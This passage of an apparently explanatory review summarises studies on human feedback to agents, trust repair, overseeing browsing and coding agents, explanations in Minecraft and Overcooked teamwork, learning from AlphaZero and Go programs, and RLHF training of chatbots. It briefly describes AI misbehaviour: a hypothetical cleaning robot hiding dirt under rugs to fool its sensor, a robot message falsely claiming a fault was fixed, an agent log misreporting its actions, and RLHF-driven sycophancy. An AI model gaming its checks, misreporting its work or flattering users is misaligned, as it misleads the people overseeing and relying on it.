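After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game for a bonus that depended on the score. People in the greatest-contrast group chose the agent most often. The difference was statistically significant compared with the random-board group (p = 0.02), but not compared with the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the group without a demonstration (p = 0.078). The tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach in the expected direction.

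More delegation is not necessarily better. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which people delegate when they trust the system more than themselves. In all four groups, participants on average considered the agent somewhat worse than themselves. If they were right, many of them would have earned more by playing than by delegating.

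In the greatest-contrast group, people who delegated had significantly better agents than people who did not. The other groups showed no such difference, which suggests that the greatest-contrast display helped people match their reliance to the agent's quality. The greatest-contrast group also ended up with the best agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group without a demonstration, which could not reject harmful updates.

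Satisfaction ratings did not reflect these benefits. The average was 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the greatest contrast and 4.61 for the random board, with no significant differences. When asked whether the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, people rated the same board significantly higher than either alternative, which is reasonable because it showed the new policy in the situations they had corrected. But a designer who relied on this rating would choose a display that left people accepting most of the harmful updates.

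### Do people assume that feedback helps?

The researchers suggest that people missed harmful updates partly because they believed feedback always helps. They cite earlier work in which users kept trusting systems after updates that reduced performance. However, updates helped more often on the corrected board than across all boards, so some people who saw the replay may have accepted a harmful update because they had watched a real improvement on that one board. The group without a demonstration could not reject updates, so the experiment does not show what people assume when they have no evidence.

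Experiments with classifiers, which label data instead of acting in an environment, suggest that whether people think a system is improving depends on the task. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to give feedback on a system whose accuracy never changed. People who corrected the boxes it drew around objects in photographs trusted it less than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought it became less accurate over time, whether or not they believed it was learning from them. In a more subjective task, choosing the words that best indicated a text's topic, correcting the system did not lower trust, and people thought it was improving.

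Correcting clear mistakes probably draws people's attention to them, whereas in a subjective task people may notice agreement more than error. The grid-world participants corrected fairly clear mistakes and had a low opinion of their agents, yet those who saw the replay still accepted most harmful updates. People can apparently think poorly of an agent and still believe its latest update improved it.

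### Listening to people and explaining

Following people's preferences can also change how they rate an agent. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) had 26 people watch a robot learn to reach a goal on a grid. Participants placed the goal and obstacles and stated a preferred route, such as passing obstacles clockwise or keeping to the north. A program called a shield replaced the robot's chosen move with the preferred one if the preferred move was safe and its Q-value was at least as high. Each person saw four versions of the robot: one followed preferences, one gave explanations, one did both and one did neither. The explanations compared the chosen move with an alternative.

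Participants rated how well they understood the robot's movements, whether they knew what it would do next and whether it behaved as expected. On a combined score, the robot that both followed their preferences and explained itself was rated significantly higher than each of the others. The robot that only gave explanations was rated no better than the one that did neither. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people may have felt disregarded by a robot that explained itself but ignored their preference. Following preferences without explaining was not significantly better than doing neither.

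People also felt safer with the robot that followed preferences and gave explanations than with the one that only followed preferences, although both robots learned by the same method. The explanations seem to have made the robot appear safer without making it safer. The study collected only ratings, so it is unknown whether the explanations made people's impressions more accurate. Following preferences also affected learning. The robot collected reward faster when people preferred north or clockwise routes, but more slowly when they preferred south or anticlockwise routes, which led it away from efficient paths.

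### Relying on a robot again and again

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) shows how explanations can preserve trust that lowers people's scores. In the study, 16 people each made 60 decisions about delivering medicine in a simulated hospital. They could send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. The robot did not learn, and its chance of success was always 75%.

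A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering. It would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. People trying to get the highest score, as instructed, should never have sent it, though some may have done so to avoid the work of steering.

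The researchers used people's choices to estimate when their trust was high or low. When trust was high, people sent the robot on 91% to 100% of deliveries, depending on the difficulty, and when it was low, they still sent it on about half. After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message.

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
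|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial of responsibility | 88% | 0% |

Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that long explanations are best for repairing trust and denials are best for preventing its loss, and they warn against dishonest denials. But none of the messages made the next delivery more likely to succeed. One long explanation claimed that a staff member had cleaned the robot's camera and that the mistake would not happen again, even though the risk of failure stayed at 25%. In terms of participants' scores, the apology was arguably the most useful message for people with high trust, because it reduced their trust the most. The study had only 16 participants, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

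Longer use could make the problem worse. The main concern in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* is people whose confidence grows over many uneventful interactions. Single-session studies cannot show that growth.

### Checking an agent's work

Language-model agents that browse the web or write code may take dozens of steps, and a person who relies on the result has to find any mistakes among them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with an agent that operates a web browser and lists its actions. Twelve employees of a technology company used it for several tasks at once. When they asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another case, a participant believed an incorrect log entry that showed three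 items added to a shopping cart, when the agent had added only two.

The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another group of twelve, people found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

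Larger studies had similar results. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised agents that wrote a plan for a task, such as booking a flight, and then carried it out. People easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these defects, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault.

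These agent studies did not vary how much people gained from checking carefully. Evidence on this comes from a decision aid that gives a single recommendation instead of acting over many steps. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment with 114 people in which larger bonuses for doing the task properly reduced over-reliance. Explanations that highlighted relevant information in a hard task also reduced it. People seem more willing to check when they gain more from it and the explanation makes it easier. The greatest-contrast display may have worked because it spared people from searching many boards for the one where an update did the most harm.

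## Teamwork experiments: explanations during a shared task

Unlike someone checking an agent's finished work, a person cooking or building alongside the agent has to read explanations while acting, which takes attention away from the task. If a message takes two seconds to read and a new one appears every ten seconds, a person who stops to read them all loses a fifth of their working time. To make up for this, the messages must make the remaining time at least 25% more productive. Teamwork experiments measure the net effect by comparing teams' scores or completion times with and without explanations.

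### Three levels of situation awareness

*Situation awareness* is a person's current knowledge of what is going on around them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report concerned mainly with military teams, uses a definition by Endsley with three levels:

- *Perceiving* what is there, for example that a teammate is chopping down a tree.
- *Comprehending* what it means, for example that the teammate is chopping because the team is short of wood.
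- *Projecting* what will happen next, for example that the teammate will mine stone once there is enough wood.

The report cites a review that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That doesn't prove that putting more information on a screen improves performance, since people who are good at a task may notice more.

The usual test of awareness freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screen and asks factual questions about what was happening. It measures what people knew at that moment rather than how well informed they felt. Because freezing disrupts the task, researchers who want to know how explanations affect both awareness and teamwork may need two separate studies.

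### Building a house in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, ran two such studies with the video game Minecraft. A person and a computer-controlled helper had to build a house from 89 pieces, such as planks, stone blocks and stairs. Only the person could build. The helper chopped wood, mined stone, crafted tools and left spare materials in a shared chest. The person's screen also showed the helper's view of the world, but the person could not send the helper messages.

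The researchers wrote the helper's policy by hand as two small decision trees. The first infers what the person is doing, such as building, chopping or crafting. The second combines this with facts such as the amount of wood in the chest to choose the helper's next action. The researchers used a pilot with 30 people to adjust the trees so that the helper cooperated well. Because the trees are the policy, a display of them is certain to be accurate, which is harder to achieve with a learned agent.

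The researchers compared a display with no explanation, one with a short status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one that showed the trees with the active branches highlighted.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the freeze test interrupted them with three multiple-choice questions for each level of awareness.

| Level | Example of a question | Status message | Decision tree |
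|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What is the robot doing now? | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Comprehending | Does the robot take into account whether the human is crafting? | Significant gain | Larger significant gain |
| Projecting | What will the robot do next? | No significant gain | Significant gain |

The view from the helper's position was apparently enough for people to perceive what it was doing. The tree's advantage in comprehension is unsurprising, because the tree lists the facts the helper takes into account and the questions were about those facts. These people were also only watching, so they could study the tree without falling behind on a task of their own.

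The second study measured teamwork among 30 participants, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each built the house alone, then three times with the helper, once with each display, in random order. They believed they were working with three different agents. Half saw explanations of both the helper's next action and its guess about what they were doing, and the other half saw explanations of only its next action.

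Participants' solo build times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 13 slower people novices and the 17 faster ones experts. Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with either the tree or no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without, and slower when the display included the helper's guess about them than when it did not. The paper reports statistical tests on build times but no averages in minutes, so it is unclear how much time the explanations saved or added.

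Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative helper would do, so they gained little from the display but still lost time looking at it. The extra slowdown from the fuller display fits this account. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays, so people may not have noticed the slowdown. But the evidence is not strong, because the researchers divided people into novices and experts only after seeing the two clusters, and the reported test for the experts' slowdown corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04.

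Both groups rated the helper as more intelligent and reported feeling closer to it when they saw the tree than when they saw no explanation, although its policy was the same in both cases. As in the trust experiments, ratings were a poor indicator of which display worked best.

### A learned teammate that announces its subtasks

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations from an agent that had learned its policy. They used Overcooked, a game in which two players share a small kitchen, put onions in pots and serve the soup for a joint score. The agent's policy has two levels. A "manager" chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and a "worker" chooses the movements to carry it out. Each subtask has a name, so a program can announce the agent's actual choice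 without a second model to interpret it.

In a pilot with eight students, announcing the subtask at every step overwhelmed people. The final version announced it only when the person was in the agent's way, the subtask was essential to finishing a soup, the agent had walked a long way, or the agent changed subtask. Announcements were at least six seconds apart. One group read them in a bar at the bottom of the screen, a second heard a synthetic voice speak the same words, and a third received no explanations. The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, each played four games of 80 seconds.

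| Measure | No explanations (14 people) | Text (14 people) | Voice (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The average score across the two groups with explanations was 114 points, 11 fewer than in the group without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test, runs from about 25 points worse to 4 points better with explanations. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the explanations could have helped slightly or done considerable harm. With this sample, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

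People who received explanations improved faster, though again the difference was not significant (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent. But judging by the averages and rates of improvement, the group with explanations started about 18 points behind the other group and was still about 4 points behind in the last game. They may have improved faster mostly because they started slowly, perhaps while getting used to the announcements. A longer experiment could show whether they would overtake the group without explanations.

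Score and workload did not differ significantly between voice and text, but text was easier to miss. One participant, who had been watching the middle of the screen, noticed the messages only in the last game.

The bond people felt was significantly weaker with voice explanations than with text explanations or none. Of the 13 rating scales, only this one differed significantly after correction for the number of scales. This is the opposite of the Minecraft result, where explanations made people feel closer to the helper.

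Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to broken promises. The manager chooses a subtask again at every step, ten times a second, with no plan committing it to its previous choice. When the agent announces that it will fetch an onion, the announcement is true, but it may be false a moment later. People hear a spoken statement of intent as a commitment, so they feel let down when the agent does something else. One person in the text group noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, and started paying more attention to what it did. Someone in the voice group had expected to become better synchronized with the agent, but felt that it got in the way more with every game.

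The Minecraft helper fits this account because it completes each action before choosing the next, so its status message normally stays true until the action is over. But the two studies differ in the game, the agent and the participants. A direct test would give two agents the same voice and make only one finish each subtask it announces. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) proposes a relevant measure, how often a system revises its projections, and treats this as part of the system's own situation awareness.

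The voice itself is another possible cause. Each participant's browser supplied it, so its quality varied, and an unpleasant voice could weaken the bond even if the agent did what it announced. Only ten people heard the voice, so the result needs replication.

### Drawing the next moves on the map

Announcing a subtask tells people what the agent is trying to do, but not how it will do it. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead showed people the agent's predicted actions. They trained a separate neural network on recordings of an Overcooked agent's games. The network uses the last ten steps of play to predict the agent's next three actions, which appear as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor. The method needs no access to the agent's internals.

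The 87 participants saw these predictions, random predictions or none. Each person played in five kitchens with two agents, one trained only with copies of itself and the other trained with a variety of partners. Real predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. Random ones did not, so arrows on the screen were not enough by themselves. In the fifth kitchen, most teams had one player fill the pots while the other served, and their paths rarely crossed, so knowing the agent's next move helped little.

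The predictions helped even though they were often wrong. During play with people, between 60% and 87% of the predicted actions were correct, depending on the kitchen and the agent. The network was usually less accurate with people than with the artificial partners in its test data, probably because people behave in more varied ways.

Several differences could explain why these arrows helped and Fernandes and Sardinha's announcements did not. The arrows appeared on the map, where players were already looking. They covered only three actions, or 0.6 seconds at the game's five steps per second, which left the agent little time to change course. A new prediction replaced the old one at each step, so it didn't seem like a promise. Wang and colleagues had also slowed the game down to give people more time to play, and it ran at half the speed of Fernandes and Sardinha's. Neither study varied these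 factors separately, so it is unclear which matter.

### Editing a teammate between rounds

When people read explanations between rounds, they don't have to read and act at the same time. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, assigned 50 people to five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in each of two Overcooked kitchens. Four groups started with the same agent, whose policy was a decision tree learned by reinforcement learning, and the fifth played with a neural network.

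| Agent | Between rounds |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | The person could edit the tree |
| Decision tree | A program retrained the tree for five minutes and showed it to the person |
| Decision tree | The person saw the tree, which never changed |
| Decision tree | The person saw nothing |
| Neural network | The person saw nothing |

Seeing the tree without being able to edit it had no measurable effect on scores, even though people could read it between rounds. Time pressure is therefore not the only reason an explanation may fail to help. The simplified trees had only two or three possible outcomes, so people could perhaps learn as much by playing. If the agent follows a poor rule, knowing the rule helps only if the person can change it or work around it.

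In the larger kitchen, players could work separately but earned more by sharing ingredients. There, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people who could only look at it, and they improved over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to pass things to each other, no group improved significantly.

The neural network scored significantly higher than all four tree groups in the kitchen with the barrier. In the larger kitchen, it beat every tree group except the one that could edit. The network was a stronger player from the start, so these results do not show that readable policies are worse teammates in general. In the larger kitchen, the network averaged 295 points with its training partner, while the tree averaged 171. Two simple scripted programs earned 408 points there by sharing ingredients.

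Later work suggests that the gap came from how the trees were trained. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a policy as a readable tree. One part predicts what the partner will do and the other chooses the agent's action, much like the two trees in the Minecraft helper. After the agent plays a game using the tree, the language model identifies the branch that caused problems and rewrites it. The new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. The agent does not need the language model during play, so it responds quickly.

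This tree had a higher average score with unfamiliar artificial partners than all eight other methods tested in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and player position. Those methods included the one that produced the neural network in the editing experiment. A policy can therefore be both readable and strong, at least in this game. The scores do not show whether the agent's partner benefits from reading the tree.

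### Timing, workload and skill

The National Academies distinguish a real-time display of what a system is doing from an explanation of why it did something. They argue that people with a high workload generally cannot absorb extensive explanations and should receive them before or after the action. The Minecraft results are consistent with this advice, since novices benefited from a short phrase but not from a tree. Researchers disagree about whether people in demanding military settings can use even a real-time display or need the information in training and debriefings instead.

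Explaining an agent beforehand also has risks. In Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues' *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), 60 people worked with an agent on a fast-paced surveillance task. Some first read documentation about the agent, some trained with it, and some had no preparation. Both kinds of preparation helped people develop sophisticated team strategies sooner, and those who read the documentation developed them soonest. But the documentation made people too cautious to achieve high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured training and time to explore.

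Workload depends on the person's role as well as the length of the message. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and others in which people decided whether to follow an agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty further increased correct acceptance by 2% and correct rejection by 14%, and people did not report a higher workload. Reading the explanation was part of making the decision, whereas a cook in Overcooked has to look away from the work to read a message.

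Explanations may be less useful to people who are good at the task, because they may already anticipate what a sensible teammate will do, as the Minecraft experts perhaps did. But people who are good at reading the explanation can do more with it. In the editing experiment, participants who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the larger kitchen. Their average rating of the editing tool's usability was 58, and the ratings varied widely; the researchers counted scores above 75 as good. Designers therefore need to know how well users understand both the task and the form of the explanation.

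An agent can also make coordination easier by adapting to its partner, which may leave less to explain. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an Overcooked agent that adjusted to its partner's skill and style scored 22% to 47% higher with people than an earlier method did. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people reported a lower workload and greater team success with an agent trained for mutual adaptation than with a comparison agent. Neither comparison tests adaptation against explanation. Combining the two could be difficult, because an accurate explanation may become inaccurate as the agent keeps changing to suit its partner.

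## Skilled players: learning new concepts from superhuman agents

People who learn an idea from an agent can keep using it on their own, whereas a teammate's explanations help them only while they work with that teammate. Board games are a good place to look for this kind of learning because some agents play far better than any person and learned without human teaching. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself.

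AlphaZero never saw a human game, but according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can find many human chess concepts in its neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They first released the study as a preprint in 2023.

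### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero's network turns a position into thousands of internal numbers, which it uses to estimate who is winning and which moves are promising. A search then tries out continuations and picks the best. AlphaZero has no list of named concepts like the one designers gave SCoBots, so researchers have to find its concepts among the internal numbers.

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a *direction* in these numbers, meaning a set of weights v. If z is the list of internal numbers for a position, the weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. They find the weights as follows:

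1. They take positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. They record the continuation that AlphaZero chooses and several that it rejects, which branch off at different moves.
3. They look for weights that give the chosen continuation at least as high a sum as the rejected ones at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reverse the comparison.
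4. Among the weights that qualify, they take those with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero.

Suppose the network had only three internal numbers. Two successive positions in the chosen line have the values (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1), and the matching positions in a rejected line have (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 5). The weights (0, 1, 0) give sums of 5 and 6 for the chosen line and 3 and 2 for the rejected one, so they qualify. But (0, 0, −1) qualifies too, which is why it helps to compare several rejected lines. The real layers have up to 16,384 numbers. (Weights of zero would also satisfy the printed condition, so a working version has to demand some margin.)

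The same weights then pick out example positions, called *prototypes*. A position is a prototype if the weights also separate AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected line in that position.

Many of the directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers apply two filters. The first tests whether another agent can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers train it on some prototypes and test it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

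The second filter tests whether the concept is missing from human games. The researchers ran 17,184 positions through the network and found the main directions in which its activations vary, once for AlphaZero's games and once for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct it more accurately than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

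Neither filter is conclusive. When tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions, so the prototypes taught some general skill as well as the concept. A direction that is less typical of a sample of human games may still correspond to something a grandmaster knows.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they looked for the best continuation unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

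| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes that include eight rises and two falls must give a standard error of at least 0.3. At 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

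The bigger problem is that the study had no control group to rule out practice effects. No grandmasters solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and none saw solutions to unrelated puzzles instead, although the student networks had a control of this second kind. Random assignment of puzzles to the first and third phases prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, chance differences could be large.

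Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely for players who routinely search for such moves anyway. But answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so a player who had only picked up the program's style would also have scored higher.

The players described the moves as "something new", "not natural" and "very complicated", which suggests that the moves were unfamiliar to them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage, and without that pawn move White would be lost.

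The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, but the concept is hard to define. The researchers describe it loosely as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends. They admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common, so the players may have learned either one concept or several useful tricks.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Field data cover far more players. In March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol using moves that broke with tradition. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing move 37, the most famous of these moves, at 1 in 10,000.

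*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. In every position, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality of the player's move is 100 minus the difference between these estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the quality is 97.

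The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Games also became more novel, as measured by how early they reached a sequence of moves not found in any earlier recorded game.

New moves improved most. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and these new moves by 1.11, which left the new moves only slightly worse than the others.

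Pure memorization of the program's moves cannot easily explain why players improved. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, although 99% of games have already reached new positions by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Players could still have copied moves from other programs, or good moves that KataGo ranked second.

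Experts can also become more alike as they improve. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied corner openings, the standard sequences of eight moves that players have refined over centuries. A sequence that had almost never appeared before 2017 soon became the most popular, making up 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose from 8–13% to as much as 37%. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding, because players can abandon the old sequences and settle on the same few new ones.

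The shift was larger among the strongest players. Choi and colleagues argue that learning from the programs takes expertise because they do not explain their moves. That is plausible, but players can adopt a popular opening without understanding it.

### Moves alone, or moves with analysis?

AlphaGo gave professionals only its moves. From October 2017, Leela Zero, a free program, let players enter any position and see its candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this sequence to study which kind of information helps players learn. In 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, the gap between human and machine moves barely narrowed after AlphaGo but narrowed markedly after Leela Zero. The gains were confined to each player's first 50 moves.

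A before-and-after comparison like this cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as a surge of interest in studying Go. South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and players who were serving provided a comparison group because they had little access to the programs. Their moves did not noticeably improve. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier paper on the same data, estimates how much more the gap narrowed for players with access.

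| Period | Extra narrowing of the gap, in percentage points per move | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| After AlphaGo, before Leela Zero | 0.076 | 0.133 |
| After Leela Zero | 0.278 | 0.094 |

Only the second figure is statistically significant. A check on players who served in 2015, before either program, found no significant effect of military service itself. This is the best evidence in these Go studies that access to the programs caused the improvement.

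The result is weaker evidence that seeing the analysis made the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the first period runs from a narrowing of about 0.34 points to a widening of 0.18, so AlphaGo's moves alone could have helped just as much. Besides showing its analysis, Leela Zero let players query any position as often as they liked, including positions from their own games, whereas before they had only a limited set of published games. More examples and faster feedback might have helped even without the win estimates or expected continuations.

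The researchers call what Leela Zero displays its "reasoning processes", while Choi and colleagues say that such programs do not explain. Both descriptions are defensible, because the display shows what the program expects to happen but the player has to work out why. The reward forecasts in the Ms. Pacman experiment were similar. Professionals can apparently work out the reasons, at least in the opening, whereas most lay observers could not infer an agent's goal from a forecast.

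### Why chess players gained less

The same kind of program had no such effect on elite chess. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) compared 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with those of a leading chess program. The moves came from each year's top 20 players, top 20 under age 20 and top 20 over 65. The best players improved gradually over the decades, while the juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The researchers found no comparable jump in either group after programs like AlphaZero arrived in the late 2010s. Both groups' moves got worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games and playing from home during the pandemic.

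Chess players probably had less left to learn than Go players. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, chess programs had already reached about 3,050 before AlphaZero, compared with 2,850 for the best human players. In Go, the best human players were rated near 4,000 and the leading program before DeepMind's about 2,000. New programs then passed 5,000, so professionals suddenly had much stronger play to learn from.

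The chess study may also have missed some learning. It left out the first ten moves of every game because elite players know them as established theory, but players would most easily apply new opening ideas in those moves. Average accuracy is a poor measure of a change in style. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player". He began to sacrifice pieces more often for long-term activity and went 125 games unbeaten, yet his measured accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below his 2012–13 peak.

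### Beyond board games

Games make this kind of learning unusually easy to measure. A stronger program can grade every move within seconds, and experts can practise on as many positions as they like. A doctor, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and even then the patient might have recovered without it. Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could be a framework for other systems, but they tested it only on AlphaZero in standard chess.

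A network's concepts may also apply less widely than its results suggest. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. People who learned from such a network might not know where its concepts stop working.

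The grandmasters had to infer AlphaZero's ideas from examples. *AI Finds A Way* notes that newer models can justify their moves in English, which could make superhuman play accessible to weaker players. However, these justifications may be inaccurate even when they are clear.

Learning from an agent also requires that the agent have the right goal. In chess, winning is the only goal, so a surprising plan that wins is worth studying. Suppose someone applied the same method to a cleaning robot that had learned to lay rugs over dirt so that its sensor would not detect it. Only the chosen plans would include rugs, so the method could extract "cover the dirt" as a concept. This concept would pass both filters, because another agent could learn it and it would be rare in recordings of people cleaning.

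## Deployed language models: human feedback at scale

Advice and conversation have no equivalent of a chess result to show whether an answer was good, so companies that train chatbots ask people which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the agent, the conversation so far is the state, and the response is the action.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

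1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This data set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six preference comparisons. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices.
3. The language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring responses more likely.

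The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula or a close variant. It learns from a limited number of human judgements and can then score any number of new responses, but it also learns any biases in those judgements.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks that required using only the supplied information, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had not provided any training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so it had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. It still sometimes accepted false premises in questions.

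Companies have since added other sources of feedback. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that training now often includes synthetic data generated from a written specification or "constitution" for the model's behaviour, though human feedback still plays a central role. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its reward signals address whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its specification, and whether users like them.

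For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by checking correctness, for example by running tests on code or a proof checker on a proof. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that if such a reward gives wrong answers higher scores, it was badly specified. A reward model trained on human feedback may do the same because it accurately reflects what people prefer. Checkable rewards avoid that problem, but they aren't available for tasks such as giving advice about a quarrel, because nobody can write a program that checks whether the advice is sound.

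### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

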